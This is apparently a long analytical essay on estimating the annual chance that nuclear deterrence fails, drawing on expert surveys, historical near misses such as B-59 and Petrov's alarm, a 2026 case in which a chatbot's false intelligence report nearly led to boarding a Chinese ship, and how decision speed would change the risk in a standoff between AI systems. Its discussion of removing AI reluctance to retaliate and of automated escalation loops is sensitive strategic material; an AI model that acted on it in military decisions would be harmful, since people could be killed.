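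The survey also gives some indication of how likely a conventional war is to turn nuclear. The median expert would roughly triple the forecast if Russia and the United States fought each other, which suggests a chance of about 15 per cent. Lundgren assumed 65 per cent. He had a much larger war in mind and did not require 10 million deaths, but the two estimates are far apart even allowing for those differences.

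The earlier Lugar survey, from 2005, asked about nuclear attacks by terrorists as well as by states. The median answer was a 20 per cent chance of an attack within ten years, or 2.2 per cent a year. No attack came, but that is weak evidence against a 20 per cent forecast. The figure is of little use for deterrence between states, since 79 per cent of respondents expected any attack to come from terrorists.

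Estimates depend on the size of the event, even within a single survey. Experts polled at Oxford in 2008 gave answers equivalent to 0.39 per cent a year for a nuclear war that kills at least a million people, and 0.12 per cent for one that kills a billion. Rethink Priorities' *How likely is a nuclear exchange between the US and Russia?* uses that poll among its sources and estimates 1.1 per cent a year for any nuclear war and 0.38 per cent for one between those two countries. The lower figure equals the average of three very different estimates: Barrett and colleagues' 0.9 per cent, 0.24 per cent from a 2015 survey, and 0.01 per cent inferred from superforecasters' answers in 2018.

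Estimates of the risk of nuclear war in a single year can differ widely, as they did after Russia invaded Ukraine in 2022. Metaculus' *Russia-Ukraine Conflict* (2022) reported that its professional forecasters put the chance of a full-scale nuclear war beginning that year at 0.35 per cent. Hellman's *Sixty Years After the Cuban Missile Crisis* (2022) compared the risk to the world playing Russian roulette once every 15 years before the invasion and once a year after it. With a six-chamber revolver, the yearly risk rises from about 1 per cent to 17 per cent, and the higher figure is nearly 50 times the forecasters' estimate.

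More recent surveys are harder to convert into a rate because they give the share of respondents who expect a war, not the probability of one. In both the Atlantic Council's *Welcome to 2035* (2025) and its *Welcome to 2036* (2026), 40 per cent of the strategists surveyed expected another world war within ten years. If every strategist thought a world war 55 per cent likely, all of them would expect one, and the survey result would be 100 per cent.

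### Comparing the estimates

The main estimates, with the event that each one measures:

| Source | Event | Chance per year |
|---|---|---|
| Record since 1949 | Any nuclear exchange | 0–4% |
| Hellman, three links | Nuclear use in a crisis over Cuba | 0.2–1% |
| Hellman, four links | Full-scale war from such a crisis | 0.02–0.5% |
| Hellman, order of magnitude | Full-scale nuclear war | 0.3–3% |
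| Graves | Nuclear war and nuclear winter | 0.3% |
| Barrett and colleagues | US or Russian launch on a false alarm | 0.9% median, 2% mean |
| Lundgren | Nuclear war during the Cold War | 1.3% or 2.1% |
| Lugar survey, 2005 | Any nuclear attack, including terrorism | 2.2% |
| Rethink Priorities | Any nuclear war | 1.1% |
| Rethink Priorities | US–Russian nuclear war | 0.38% |
| Metaculus | Full-scale nuclear war beginning in 2022 | 0.35% |
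| Williams and colleagues, experts | More than 10 million deaths | 0.25% |
| Williams and colleagues, superforecasters | More than 10 million deaths | 0.05% |

Several of these figures are around 1 per cent, but their agreement is weaker evidence than it seems because they share sources. Barrett and colleagues took their crisis rate from Hellman. Lundgren took Kennedy's and Bundy's odds from Hellman's 2008 paper, and Rethink Priorities drew on Barrett and colleagues. Much of the agreement goes back to the 1962 Cuban missile crisis and the judgements of a few people involved in it.

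The estimated failure rate also depends on what counts as failure. The Carnegie Endowment's *Forecasting Nuclear Escalation Risks* (2025) separates the danger of a conventional war turning nuclear from the danger of a limited nuclear war becoming all-out. A single nuclear torpedo fired at a warship would not count as deterrence failure, so estimates for "any use" are too high for this purpose, by a factor of 2 to 10 if Hellman's guess for his last link is right.

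A standoff between two AI systems also involves only one pair of rivals, whereas most surveys cover the whole world. The experts in Williams and colleagues' survey spread the danger fairly evenly over five regional rivalries, so their 0.25 per cent a year works out at about 0.05 per cent for a typical one. Lundgren's higher figure and Barrett and colleagues' mean are both about 2 per cent. A range of 0.05 to 2 per cent a year is a reasonable starting point for one pair of human-led rivals, although the superforecasters would go lower. The median lifetime of deterrence would be about 1,400 years at the lowest rate in that range and 35 years at the highest.

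### Why the range stays wide

Better data might narrow that range, but few people have tried to collect it. The National Academies describe decades of detailed American calculations of which missiles would survive an attack and which targets they could destroy, but much less work on the chance of war. The committee knew of no assessment of how the missile deployments that NATO planned in 1979 might affect that chance, and of few, if any, unclassified assessments of the effect of the programme that secured and dismantled Soviet weapons in the 1990s. Engineers studied weapon accidents closely, and American standards allow at most a one-in-a-million chance of a significant nuclear yield if a warhead's explosive goes off at a single point. But few analysts explored how an accident during an intense crisis might lead to war.

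The committee also notes the risk of doing nothing. Kennedy's blockade raised the danger of war in October 1962, but leaving the missiles in Cuba might have raised it more in later years. Estimates based on counting crises include the danger of confronting a rival but omit any danger that the confrontation removed.

Some scholars think the true rate was close to zero, but they disagree about why. The political scientist Mueller, in *The Essential Irrelevance of Nuclear Weapons*, quotes Robert Art and Kenneth Waltz, who considered the probability of war between the superpowers "practically nil" because both sides feared it would turn nuclear. Mueller himself thinks the weapons made little difference, because Soviet leaders hoped to spread revolution by subversion rather than conquest and, after two world wars, did not want a third. In the Cato Institute's *Nuclear Weapons Don't Matter*, he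 adds that the fears of Armageddon have not come true, and that the case for deterrence rests on an untested story about what would have happened without the bomb.

The absence of nuclear war so far cannot prove him right, for the same reason that it cannot prove any other low estimate. His argument about motives is stronger, and if it is correct, Lundgren's figure for conventional war is too high. The argument is weaker for wars that start from a misreading, because a government that wants peace can still launch if it believes missiles are already on their way, though it may be slower to believe it.

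For AI systems, the reason for a low failure rate matters as much as the rate itself. If fear of retaliation kept the peace, as Art and Waltz argue, two AI systems that could each do the other unacceptable harm might be similarly safe. But if the peace depended on two governments that did not want to fight each other anyway, as Mueller argues, the nuclear record could make a standoff between AI systems with conflicting aims look much safer than it would be.

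## Using near misses as evidence

Nobody has used a nuclear weapon in war since 1945, but there have been dozens of near misses, which are events that could have led to deterrence failure and did not. Near misses are useful evidence because there are no nuclear wars between nuclear-armed rivals to study, and because each near miss shows which safeguards failed and which held. It is hard to decide how much each one should count.

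### Two incidents on 27 October 1962

During the Cuban missile crisis, American warships found the Soviet submarine B-59 in the Atlantic and dropped small depth charges to make it surface. The Americans didn't know it carried a nuclear torpedo. Inside, the air was very hot, the batteries were running down and the crew had lost touch with Moscow.

Reif (2012), in *13 days*, tells the popular version of what followed. The captain believed that war had begun and prepared to fire the nuclear torpedo. Firing it required the consent of three officers, and one of them refused. Baum and colleagues found that accounts conflict on how close the submarine came to firing. In Mozgovoi's account (2002), Captain Valentin Savitsky ordered the torpedo readied and another officer, Vasili Arkhipov, would not permit the launch. In Savranskaya's account (2007), Arkhipov helped to calm Savitsky down, and the submarine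 never came close to firing.

On the same day, the American pilot Charles Maultsby flew a U-2 spy plane from Alaska towards the North Pole to collect traces of Soviet nuclear tests. The northern lights hid the stars he was steering by, and he strayed over Siberia. Soviet fighters took off to intercept him, and American fighters to protect him. The American fighters carried nuclear air-to-air missiles because of the heightened alert, and their pilots were physically able to fire them, as the political scientist Scott Sagan described in *The Limits of Safety* (1993).

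The U-2 flew too high for the Soviet fighters to reach. A navigator in Alaska talked Maultsby back on course by radio, using the stars, and he glided home with almost no fuel. Khrushchev complained to Kennedy the next day that Soviet forces could easily have taken the plane for a nuclear bomber. Nobody had designed a safeguard for this situation. It ended well because of the plane's altitude, a resourceful navigator and Soviet commanders who did not assume it was a bomber.

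### Two false alarms

On 9 November 1979, screens at the North American Aerospace Defense Command (NORAD) in Colorado and at other American command posts showed a massive Soviet missile attack. A training tape simulating an attack was running on the live warning system. Officers called a Threat Assessment Conference, the middle of three alarm levels in the American procedure. Fighters and the president's emergency command plane took off, though the president was not aboard.

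Within about six minutes, officers had checked directly with the satellites and radar stations, which had detected nothing. This planned safeguard worked because the sensor data came by a route that the tape could not affect.

Stanislav Petrov, the Soviet duty officer, had less evidence to work with in September 1983, when a new satellite system reported one American missile launch and then four more. He told his superiors that the alarm was false because he expected a real first strike to involve far more than five missiles, he did not trust the new system, and ground radar showed nothing. He later said that he had been far from certain. Sunlight reflected from high clouds had triggered the satellite warnings.

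Petrov was the first person to assess the alarm, and he dismissed it, so nobody knows what his superiors would have done if he had reported it as a real attack. They might have waited for radar confirmation. The popular claim that he single-handedly prevented a nuclear war is true only if they would not have waited.

### The Chinese ship in 2026

A more recent case involves AI directly. On 18 September 2026, Lillis and Cohen reported in *US military had close call after using AI for false intelligence report* that American forces had planned to intercept a Chinese ship in the Middle East that spring, during the war with Iran. A false intelligence report had identified the ship's cargo as components of a nuclear weapons programme.

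*AI Error Nearly Triggered U.S. Intercept of Chinese Ship, CNN Reports* (Schuler, 2026) describes how a special operations analyst asked a chatbot about intelligence on a Chinese ship's manifest. The chatbot combined public information with classified intercepts and misidentified the cargo. The analyst then used AI again to turn the answer into a standard intelligence report, and the familiar format apparently made it look like ordinary analysis. Officials examined the underlying intelligence only shortly before the planned boarding, when they found the mistake and called off the operation.

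The whole account rests on anonymous sources. Four people told CNN about the plan to intercept the ship. According to the passages reproduced in Slashdot's *Fake AI Intelligence Almost Made the US Military Start a War* (2026), two of them said armed personnel were preparing to board. One of those two and another source said military planes were already in the air. Only one source said the report "almost started a war". CNN could not find out what the ship was really carrying. Feng (2026) notes in *False AI-generated US intelligence highlights urgent need for China-US cooperation* that CNN also could not find out whether the chatbot was a commercial or government product.

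Retellings have already introduced differences about who caught the error. According to the Jerusalem Post's *US nearly launches military operation over AI-generated information*, a special operations analyst discovered that AI had generated the report, but according to CNN, the analyst wrote the report and other officials discovered the problem. The difference matters because a safeguard that depends on the person who made the mistake is much weaker than a check by someone else.

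The American government has neither confirmed nor denied the story. The Pentagon and Special Operations Command Pacific did not respond to CNN, and US Central Command did not immediately answer a request for comment, according to The Straits Times' *Flawed AI-linked intel almost led US to board China ship* (2026). Europa Press' *EEUU defiende su "verificación rigurosa" de Inteligencia* (2026) reported that an unnamed defence official later declined to discuss specific intelligence reports or alleged plans, but said the Pentagon was committed to "rigorous verification" of intelligence and responsible use of new technology. It added that Beijing had not commented.

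Boarding a ship would have been a skirmish at most. Deterrence would have failed only if the boarding had gone ahead, China had responded with force, and the fighting had grown into a large attack. The case is better evidence of how easily an AI error can enter military planning than of how close two nuclear powers came to war. Such errors may not be rare. TechSpot's *An AI hallucination nearly started a war between the US and China* notes that officials told CNN of other AI hallucinations in military use, and that analysts reportedly face growing pressure to send out reports faster.

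### Weighting the cases

An analyst can turn near misses into a failure rate by estimating the probability that each one would have ended in deterrence failure. The sum of these probabilities is the expected number of failures, and dividing it by the years of observation gives a yearly rate.

The weight has to reflect the danger at the start of the incident, because in hindsight every weight is zero, since none of these events led to war. For B-59, the weight is the chance that the captain tries to fire, times the chance that nobody stops him, times the chance that a nuclear torpedo leads to a large attack. Someone who believes Mozgovoi's account might choose 50, 40 and 50 per cent, which gives a weight of 10 per cent, while someone who believes Savranskaya's might choose 5, 10 and 20 per cent, which gives 0.1 per cent.

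For the Chinese ship, low estimates might be a one-in-ten chance that officials missed the error and a one-in-1,000 chance that a boarding led to a large attack. High estimates might be one in two and one in 50, respectively. The weights below are invented, but people who have studied these events could defend either column.

| Near miss | Low weight | High weight |
|---|---|---|
| Submarine B-59, 1962 | 0.1% | 10% |
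| Stray U-2, 1962 | 0.1% | 2% |
| NORAD training tape, 1979 | 0.01% | 1% |
| Petrov's alarm, 1983 | 0.1% | 10% |
| Chinese ship, 2026 | 0.01% | 1% |
| **Expected failures** | **0.0032** | **0.24** |
| **Rate per year over 77 years** | **0.004%** | **0.3%** |

With the high weights, the chance of at least one failure is 22 per cent. The high rate is within the 0.05 to 2 per cent a year that other estimates suggest, and the low rate is far below it. The high rate implies a median lifetime of about 220 years, and the low rate about 17,000 years. Both columns cover the same events, so the 75-fold difference between the rates comes entirely from judgements about what might have happened.

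In the high column, B-59 and Petrov supply more than four fifths of the total. Lundgren's estimate for Cold War mishaps also depends heavily on the 1983 alarm. A convincing new document about either case could change the estimate more than several further years of peace would.

Minor incidents can also matter if there are enough of them. Baum and colleagues' list has 60 entries, and adding 55 lesser incidents at 1 per cent each would raise the high total from 0.24 to 0.79 expected failures, or about 1 per cent a year. Nobody can tell from the historical record whether a minor false alarm deserves a weight of 1 per cent or one in a million, yet that choice could determine most of the estimate.

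Secrecy makes the list of known near misses too short, since governments have little reason to publish their mistakes. The story of the Soviet submarine B-59 took decades to emerge. Retelling can make the list too long, because writers tend to repeat the most dramatic version of an event. Reif presented the divided vote on B-59 as settled fact five years after Savranskaya had disputed how close the crew came to firing.

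An analyst who doesn't know what weights to use might adopt the uniform prior that Barrett and colleagues used for false alarms. Five near misses in 77 years then give a rate of 0.9 per cent a year, and sixty give 1.3 per cent. Because twelve times as many near misses raise the estimate by only about a third, a long list is less alarming than it looks, unless there is evidence about how close each one came to ending badly.

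### Luck or safeguards

Experts disagree about that evidence. Baum and colleagues contrast a 2014 study by Patricia Lewis and colleagues, who argued that many incidents came quite close to nuclear war, with a 2017 article by the French strategist Bruno Tertrais, who argued that none had since 1945. Tertrais credits cautious leaders and effective controls on nuclear weapons. He sees a false alarm that officers identify within minutes as an example of a system working as intended.

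Sagan takes near misses as signs of fragility. He drew on the sociologist Charles Perrow's theory of "normal accidents", which holds that systems with many closely connected parts sometimes fail in ways nobody foresaw. Extra safeguards help less than their designers expect, because they add complexity and can fail together. Sagan also found that military organisations often learned little from their mistakes, partly because the people involved had reasons to hide them. In a 1995 book written with Waltz, he cited these dangers in response to Waltz's claim that deterrence makes nuclear war extremely unlikely.

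The absence of war favours Tertrais over Sagan, but not by much. Suppose that each serious near miss has a 10 per cent chance of ending in war if Sagan is right and a 0.1 per cent chance if Tertrais is right. Getting through five near misses without a war is then 1.7 times as likely if Tertrais is right, and getting through 20 is eight times as likely. Better evidence has to come from how far the incidents escalated and why they stopped.

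If safeguards work independently, each should catch most of what gets past the one before. The American warning data for 1977 to 1983 allow a rough check. Between one in 50 and one in 300 of the lowest-level alarms led to a Threat Assessment Conference. There were six of these conferences in those seven years, and no false alarm reached the highest level. If the next safeguard were equally effective, a false alarm would reach the president once every 60 to 350 years. For routine false alarms, this pattern supports Tertrais's view.

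The calculation assumes that safeguards do not share a weakness. The training tape put the same false attack on screens at several command posts, so officers who compared screens would have found no discrepancy. Only the original sensor data exposed the error. Evidence that checks often rely on the same data, software or assumptions would support Sagan, even if every alarm so far had ended safely.

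If safeguards work as Tertrais believes, serious incidents should become rarer as organisations fix their causes, whereas Sagan would expect new kinds of failure to replace the old ones. After the 1979 alarm, NORAD moved its testing to a separate site, but in June 1980 a faulty computer chip put false missiles on the screens again. One example proves little, and a fair test would need a complete list of incidents over several decades, including those that governments still keep secret.

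Unannounced drills would provide the most direct evidence. If 200 officers in Petrov's position each received a realistic false alarm, the share who reported it as real would give an estimate of one of the probabilities that make up a near miss's weight. Tegmark (2015) says in *Nuclear War from a Cosmic Perspective* that the military stages fake alerts to find and replace people who refuse to follow launch procedures. These drills remove some of the hesitation that a safety test would try to measure.

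The available evidence seems to support Tertrais on the handling of routine false alarms and Sagan on crises. The warning system produced hundreds of alarms and a clear pattern of recovery. There is no comparable set of cases involving submarines under depth-charge attack, and no safeguard designed for the situation came into play with either B-59 or the stray U-2.

### What survivors can count

*Anthropic Shadow* (2010), by Milan Ćirković, Anders Sandberg and Nick Bostrom, argues that the historical record is misleading about events that could kill everyone. Only survivors can count near misses, and they will never find such a catastrophe in their own past, however likely it was. If they estimate the risk from past frequencies, they will underestimate it.

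Imagine 1,000 planets, half of which go through a crisis with a 90 per cent chance of killing everyone. The 500 planets without a crisis all survive, along with 50 of the others. Among the 550 surviving planets, only 9 per cent have a crisis in their history, although the true chance of one was 50 per cent. The inhabitants would underestimate it by a factor of 5.5. In general, if P is the chance of the crisis and Q the chance of surviving it, the factor is

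(1 − P + P × Q) / Q.

The factor grows without limit as Q approaches zero, so the record is least informative about the deadliest events. The argument applies to near misses as well as wars, because a planet that has had many dangerous near misses is less likely to have anyone left to record them.

The philosopher Teruji Thomas rejects this conclusion in *Dispelling the Anthropic Shadow* (2024). Thomas agrees that nobody could observe their own extinction, but argues that this does not bias estimates based on the historical record, because survival is itself evidence. In a well-known example, a prisoner faces a firing squad of 50 skilled marksmen, and they all miss. The prisoner could not have observed being dead, but still has good reason to suspect that the marksmen missed on purpose.

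The disagreement can change an estimate considerably. Suppose the yearly risk of a war that kills everyone is either 0.1 or 2 per cent. The chance of surviving 77 years is 93 per cent at the low rate and 21 per cent at the high one. On Thomas's view, survival therefore multiplies the odds in favour of the low rate by 4.4. Someone who fully accepts the shadow argument replies that survival favours neither rate, because anyone able to look at the record was bound to find no such war, whichever rate was true.

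Thomas's position seems stronger, because the shadow argument starts by assuming that somebody survived, which discards information that distinguishes a safe world from a dangerous one. Similarly, the surviving inhabitants of the planets go wrong by treating themselves as a random sample of all planets. They would weigh their good fortune correctly if they also considered how likely survival was at each possible level of risk. The issue is still open, though, because philosophers disagree about how to reason from one's own existence.

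For nuclear war, the practical difference is smaller, because most scenarios leave some people alive to study what happened. If a war would have left half of today's analysts alive, even someone who accepts the shadow argument should favour the low rate by 2.8 to one, compared with 4.4 to one on Thomas's view. Both figures are small compared with the 75-fold gap between the low and high weights.

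In a standoff between AI systems, the effect depends on who keeps the records. If a failure destroyed one data centre network but left human observers alive, they could count it as they would a plane crash. If they studied only the systems still running, their sample would have ordinary survivor bias, which they could correct by including the destroyed systems.

### Would a machine hesitate?

Several of these incidents ended safely because a person doubted the information or was reluctant to act on it. Tegmark argues that Petrov departed from procedure because he was human, and that a computer in his place would have followed it. That is a fair description of a simple automatic system, but it is less clearly true of an AI system that can reason about whether its sensors are wrong.

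Petrov's main argument was a judgement of probability, which a machine could also make. Suppose that a real attack comes on one night in 100,000, that one real attack in 100 opens with just five missiles, and that the satellites falsely report five missiles on one night in 1,000. A five-missile alarm is then 10,000 times as likely to be false as real. If a crisis raises the chance of attack to one night in 100, the alarm is only ten times as likely to be false as real. A machine reasoning this way would doubt the alarm in both cases, but it would need good estimates of these probabilities, which nobody has measured.

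This reasoning would not have helped with the NORAD tape, which showed the kind of massive attack that officers expected. It might not have helped with the Chinese ship either, because the false conclusion arrived as a normal intelligence report. In both cases people found the error by going back to the original data. An AI system could do the same if it had separate access to that data and kept a record of where each claim came from. Tegmark worries that people may trust a computer's warning without knowing how it reached its conclusion, whereas they could question a human analyst. Two AI systems exchanging polished summaries would have the same problem.

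Arkhipov's role is harder to reproduce, because a second opinion is useful only if it can differ from the first. If three officers each have an independent 10 per cent chance of approving a mistaken launch, all three approve it one time in 1,000. Three copies of the same AI model with the same information may all give the same answer, in which case the chance stays at 10 per cent. Separately trained models using different sensors would be closer to three independent officers, but they could still share errors if they learned from similar data.

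Being able to copy AI systems does make the risk easier to estimate. Engineers could replay a recorded alarm to 1,000 copies of a system and count how many chose to attack, a test that was impossible with a human officer like Petrov. If none did, the 95 per cent upper limit on the chance of an attack would be about 0.3 per cent, provided that the replay was realistic and the system behaved as it would in a real crisis. Researchers could therefore measure how much weight to give each near miss between AI systems instead of guessing. Tests that insert accidents into simulated crises are a first step towards this.

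Some human hesitation has little to do with evidence. Tegmark imagines a president who can reach the launch codes only by stabbing a friend who carries them next to her heart. Having to kill one person directly might make the president think harder about killing millions. Pressing a button removes some of that reluctance, and handing the decision to an AI system in advance removes more. Developers could train a system to refuse mass killing, but then a rival might stop believing the threat of retaliation. A state or company that relied on the threat would have a reason to train out that reluctance, much as the fake alerts Tegmark describes remove officers who will not launch.

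A system that will still be able to retaliate after an attack can wait for confirmation without weakening its threat. But even a system that reasons as carefully as Petrov may decide that it cannot wait if it expects to lose everything within seconds.

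## Converting human years into AI time

The yearly failure rates from the nuclear record are based on governments that took hours or days to make their most serious decisions. A system that thought 100 times faster could make a century's worth of decisions in one year. Whether it would also face a century's worth of risk in that year depends on where the risk comes from.

Calendar risk is the part of the failure rate that depends only on how much calendar time passes. Its causes include hardware faults, natural events and the actions of third parties. *Nuclear War and Computer-Generated Nuclear Alerts* (Campbell, 1985) lists false alarms that American radars raised over a flock of Canada geese in the 1950s, and over meteor showers and reflections from the moon in the 1960s. These events would not have happened more often if the officers had thought faster.

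Decision risk is the risk that grows with the number of decisions or crises. Every ultimatum carries some chance that the sender has misjudged how its rival will reply, so rivals that exchange 100 times as many ultimatums in a year face more decision risk that year.

If both parts describe rivals at human speed, the conversion is

yearly failure rate = calendar risk + (speed-up factor × decision risk × change in error per decision).

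The speed-up factor is the number of decisions an AI system makes in a calendar year divided by the number people would make in the same role. The change in error is 1 if the system's decisions go wrong as often as people's, and 0.1 if they go wrong a tenth as often.

Suppose human-led rivals face a risk of 1 per cent a year, the speed-up factor is 100 and each decision is as likely to go wrong as before. If the whole 1 per cent is decision risk, the rate rises to one failure per year, and the mean lifetime of the standoff falls from 100 years to one. If only half is decision risk, the speed-up multiplies only that half, so the rate is 0.5 per cent plus 50 per cent, or 50.5 per cent a year, and the mean lifetime is about two years.

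Mean lifetime of a standoff that would face a 1 per cent yearly risk at human speed, with no change in error per decision:

| Share that is decision risk | Speed-up of 10 | Speed-up of 100 | Speed-up of 1,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 100 years | 100 years | 100 years |
| 1% | 92 years | 50 years | 9 years |
| 10% | 53 years | 9 years | 1 year |
| 50% | 18 years | 2 years | 10 weeks |
| 100% | 10 years | 1 year | 5 weeks |

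Even a small share of decision risk greatly shortens a standoff. At a speed-up of 100, raising that share from zero to a tenth cuts the mean lifetime from 100 years to nine, while raising it from a half to the whole only cuts it from two years to one. The lifetime also depends on the starting rate, which the nuclear record puts between 0.05 and 2 per cent a year. With decision risk alone and the same speed-up, that range gives mean lifetimes between 20 years and six months.

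Better decisions can offset the speed, but only if the error rate per decision falls by the same factor as the speed rises. A system that decides 100 times as often as its human-led rivals must make a hundredth as many errors per decision to make the same number of errors per year.

Lundgren's Cold War estimates, 14 per cent for crises and 35 per cent for mishaps, allow a rough guess at the split between decision risk and calendar risk. If crises count as decision risk and mishaps as calendar risk, decision risk is about a quarter of the total, or about half if the 1983 false alarm is left out. With a total risk of 1 per cent a year at human speed and a speed-up of 100, deterrence would last on average about four years in the first case and two years in the second.

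The five American alarms that led to Threat Assessment Conferences between January 1979 and June 1980 also look mostly like calendar risk, because officers who thought 100 times faster would have faced much the same alarms. Hardware failure caused two of them, according to Campbell, and the others came from a falling rocket body, a training tape and a Soviet missile exercise.

### Events that keep their own pace

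The table assumes that crises multiply as fast as decisions do, but many crises can't. The Cuban missile crisis began with weapons that the Soviet Union had to ship across the Atlantic and install. RAND treats the rise and fall of tension between the United States and Russia as an underlying cause of accidental nuclear war, and one of its scenarios involves a regional conflict near Russia. Faster thinking in Moscow or Washington would not speed up shipping or make wars on Russia's borders more frequent.

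Even a small physical delay limits the effect of faster thinking. Suppose that physical events take up 10 per cent of the time between crises, and thinking and talking take up the rest. If thinking and talking become 100 times faster, the whole cycle takes 10.9 per cent as long as before, so crises come about nine times as often. (Computer engineers call this limit Amdahl's law.) If half of a 1 per cent annual risk is decision risk, the mean lifetime is then about 20 years, compared with two years if crises came 100 times as often. If physical events take up half of the cycle, crises come at most twice as often and the mean lifetime is about 67 years.

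The Cold War was probably closer to the second case, or beyond it. Its most dangerous confrontations were years apart for reasons other than slow thinking.

Two AI systems would have more disputes that involved nothing physical. Missile flights, power line repairs and data centre construction would take as long as usual, but network intrusions, threats and software changes can happen as fast as the systems can produce them. In *Will MacAskill on AI causing a "century in a decade"*, a 2025 interview, the philosopher William MacAskill says that pure mathematics might advance very quickly with AI, while a project like the Large Hadron Collider would still take a long time to build. Finding a new way into a rival's network is more like doing mathematics, so crises over software flaws could multiply even if crises over territory did not.

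Rivals can also produce crises by reacting to each other. Campbell describes how, in 1914, one country's alert gave another a reason to go on alert, which then seemed to confirm the first country's fears. *The Probability of Accidental Nuclear War* (Marsh, 1985) discusses Bereanu's model, in which American and Soviet warning and launch systems set each other off automatically. Marsh objected that people made the decisions between a warning and a launch. With two AI systems, there might be nobody making those decisions, and a loop between them could run as fast as the loops between trading programs in a market crash.

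More crises do not always mean more time in crisis, though. Barrett and colleagues used a 2 per cent yearly chance of a crisis lasting about three weeks, which averages 0.4 days of crisis a year. Campbell counts 147 low-level missile warnings in 18 months. At that rate, a warning would occur during a crisis about once every nine years.

Suppose AI rivals had 100 times as many crises. If each lasted about five hours instead of three weeks, the total time in crisis would be the same, and a warning would coincide with a crisis no more often than before. If each still lasted three weeks because forces took that long to stand down, nearly 12 warnings a year would occur during a crisis.

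Those coincidences are dangerous because people demand less evidence in a crisis. Barrett, Baum and Hostetler (2013), in *Appendix and Supplement to “Analyzing and Reducing the Risks of Inadvertent Nuclear War”*, quote the nuclear analyst Bruce Blair's account of how NORAD judged warnings. It gave equal weight to satellites, radar and intelligence about Soviet intentions, and any two were enough for high confidence. In a crisis the intelligence already pointed to an attack, so one false sensor reading could be enough. NORAD was also prepared to count the unexplained loss of a sensor as a sign of attack. An AI system that lost contact with a data centre during a crisis might likewise treat an ordinary power cut as a sign of attack.

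### Faster events or faster thought

Speeding up events has a different effect from speeding up thought. In *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion*, MacAskill and Moorhouse (2025) imagine the developments of 1925 to 2025 taking place in ten years, with people still thinking at normal speed. In this scenario, the first atomic bomb falls on Hiroshima three months after the Manhattan Project begins, and nuclear close calls happen more than once a year. The Cuban missile crisis lasts 31 hours, and Kennedy has 20 minutes to decide how to answer Khrushchev's ultimatum.

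If events came ten times faster, people would have a tenth of the usual time to think about each one. MacAskill and Moorhouse compare this to history running at its normal pace while everyone is awake for only an hour and 40 minutes a day. They quote Robert Kennedy, who took part in the negotiations during the Cuban missile crisis and believed that a decision within 24 hours would have led to a course "filled with far more risks".

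An AI system that thinks 100 times faster while events keep their ordinary pace has 100 times as much time to think about each one. MacAskill and Moorhouse point out that if events and thought both become ten times faster, the same history happens sooner. The chance of failure in each crisis stays the same, but each calendar year contains ten times as many crises.

The pace of events sets the number of crises, and the speed of thought relative to events affects how well the rivals handle each one. Suppose that AI makes events ten times faster and thought 100 times faster. The rivals then face ten times as many crises, with ten times as much thought for each. If the extra thought halves the errors per crisis, decision risk is still five times as high as before. The extra thought would have to remove 90 per cent of those errors to keep decision risk unchanged.

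An AI system's thinking speed is often the wrong speed-up factor to use. A system that can make 100 decisions in the time a person makes one will not make 100 times as many if it has only ten times as many occasions to decide.

Any people who still had a say would live through the compressed century at human speed. Two AI systems might have ample time to consider each other's moves, while the humans who had to approve the response had Kennedy's 20 minutes or less.

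### How fast AI systems are now

*Claude Debuts Another Opus* reports that Claude Opus 5, which Anthropic released in 2026, writes 52.8 tokens a second, and that its fast mode is about 2.5 times as fast. A token is a word or a piece of one. Thompson (2026) counts about 1.33 tokens to a word in *Output per frontier AI model*, so the two speeds are roughly 2,400 and 6,000 words a minute. People speak at about 150 words a minute, which makes the model 16 to 40 times as fast as someone thinking aloud.

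Comparing output over a whole day gives a larger ratio. Thompson assumes a person produces 20,000 words a day. Opus 5 could write 3.4 million words in 24 hours at its standard speed, which is about 170 times as many. In fast mode, it could write about 430 times as many. Much of that advantage comes from working without breaks, which matters less in a role that people already fill around the clock, such as watching for missiles.

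Other sources give similar speeds. Epoch AI's *Is a compute crunch coming?* assumes that users expect at least 35 tokens a second. In *Speed vs intelligence*, Alderson recalls leading models writing 30 to 60 tokens a second and finds text too fast to skim above about 100 tokens a second. A human supervisor would struggle to follow even one copy of Opus 5 in fast mode.

However, the speed at which a model produces words is not the speed at which it makes decisions. Suppose a serious judgement takes 10,000 tokens of reasoning. Opus 5 would need just over three minutes, or about 76 seconds in fast mode. If the same judgement takes a person an hour, Opus 5 is between 19 and 47 times as fast.

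The gain is much smaller when people remain part of the process. *My picture of the present in AI* estimates that AI tools made engineers at OpenAI and Anthropic as productive as if they worked 1.6 times as fast, up from 1.4 times at the start of 2026. The estimate is from earlier in the year and is probably out of date, but it shows that a whole organisation can move much more slowly than its models write.

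A 20- to 50-fold speed-up seems realistic today for a system that decides alone. A 100-fold speed-up would require somewhat faster hardware or shorter reasoning, and a 1,000-fold speed-up is speculative. If people have to approve each step, the speed-up may be twofold or less.

Running more copies of an AI system does not make any single line of thought faster. MacAskill and Moorhouse estimate that the number of AI systems at a given level of ability could grow about 25-fold a year, because each year companies have about 2.5 times as much computing power for running models and use it about ten times as efficiently. A company can use that growth to run more copies or to let each one reason for longer. A hundred copies can investigate a hundred alarms at once, but they can't finish a three-minute chain of reasoning in two seconds, because each step depends on the one before.

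The effect of copies on the failure rate depends on which of them can attack. If 100 copies advise one decision-maker, the number of decisions stays the same and errors may fall, but each copy adds risk if it can attack on its own. If 1,000 such copies each have an independent one-in-a-million chance per year of attacking by accident, together they add 0.1 per cent a year to the failure rate. If the number of copies grew 25-fold each year, there would be 625,000 after two years, adding more than 60 per cent a year.

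### When an alarm outlasts the time to decide

Speed can also make a standoff safer by letting a system recognise a false alarm before it has to respond. The Future of Life Institute's *How Could a Failed Computer Chip Lead to Nuclear War?* notes that warning officers could sort out most false alarms if they had enough time. In the 1980s, several researchers built models around that time limit.

Marsh describes a model by Linn Sennott and Brian Crissey in which officers try to find the cause of an alarm and launch if they have not found it by the last moment their own missiles could get away. In *Accidental Nuclear War*, Wallace, Crissey and Sennott (1986) concluded that if the superpowers adopted launch on warning, a false alarm serious enough to trigger an attack would occur in about half of all lengthy crises.

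Barrett and colleagues later used the same idea. They assumed that officers resolve most alarms quickly and that a few drag on, in a pattern that makes the chance of an alarm outlasting the decision time

exp(−w / y),

where w is the decision time and y is the average time it takes to resolve an alarm. Their most likely value for y is 3.5 minutes. For American leaders facing missiles from Russian territory, the most likely decision time is about 20 minutes on the evidence of one kind of sensor and 15 if they wait for a second kind to confirm it. For missiles from a nearby submarine, the figures are about three minutes and almost nothing.

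At Campbell's rate of low-level warnings, a 30-day crisis would bring about eight.

| Decision time | One alarm outlasts it | At least one of eight does | At least one of eight, if alarms take a tenth as long to resolve |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 minutes | 0.3% | 3% | under 0.1% |
| 9 minutes | 8% | 47% | under 0.1% |
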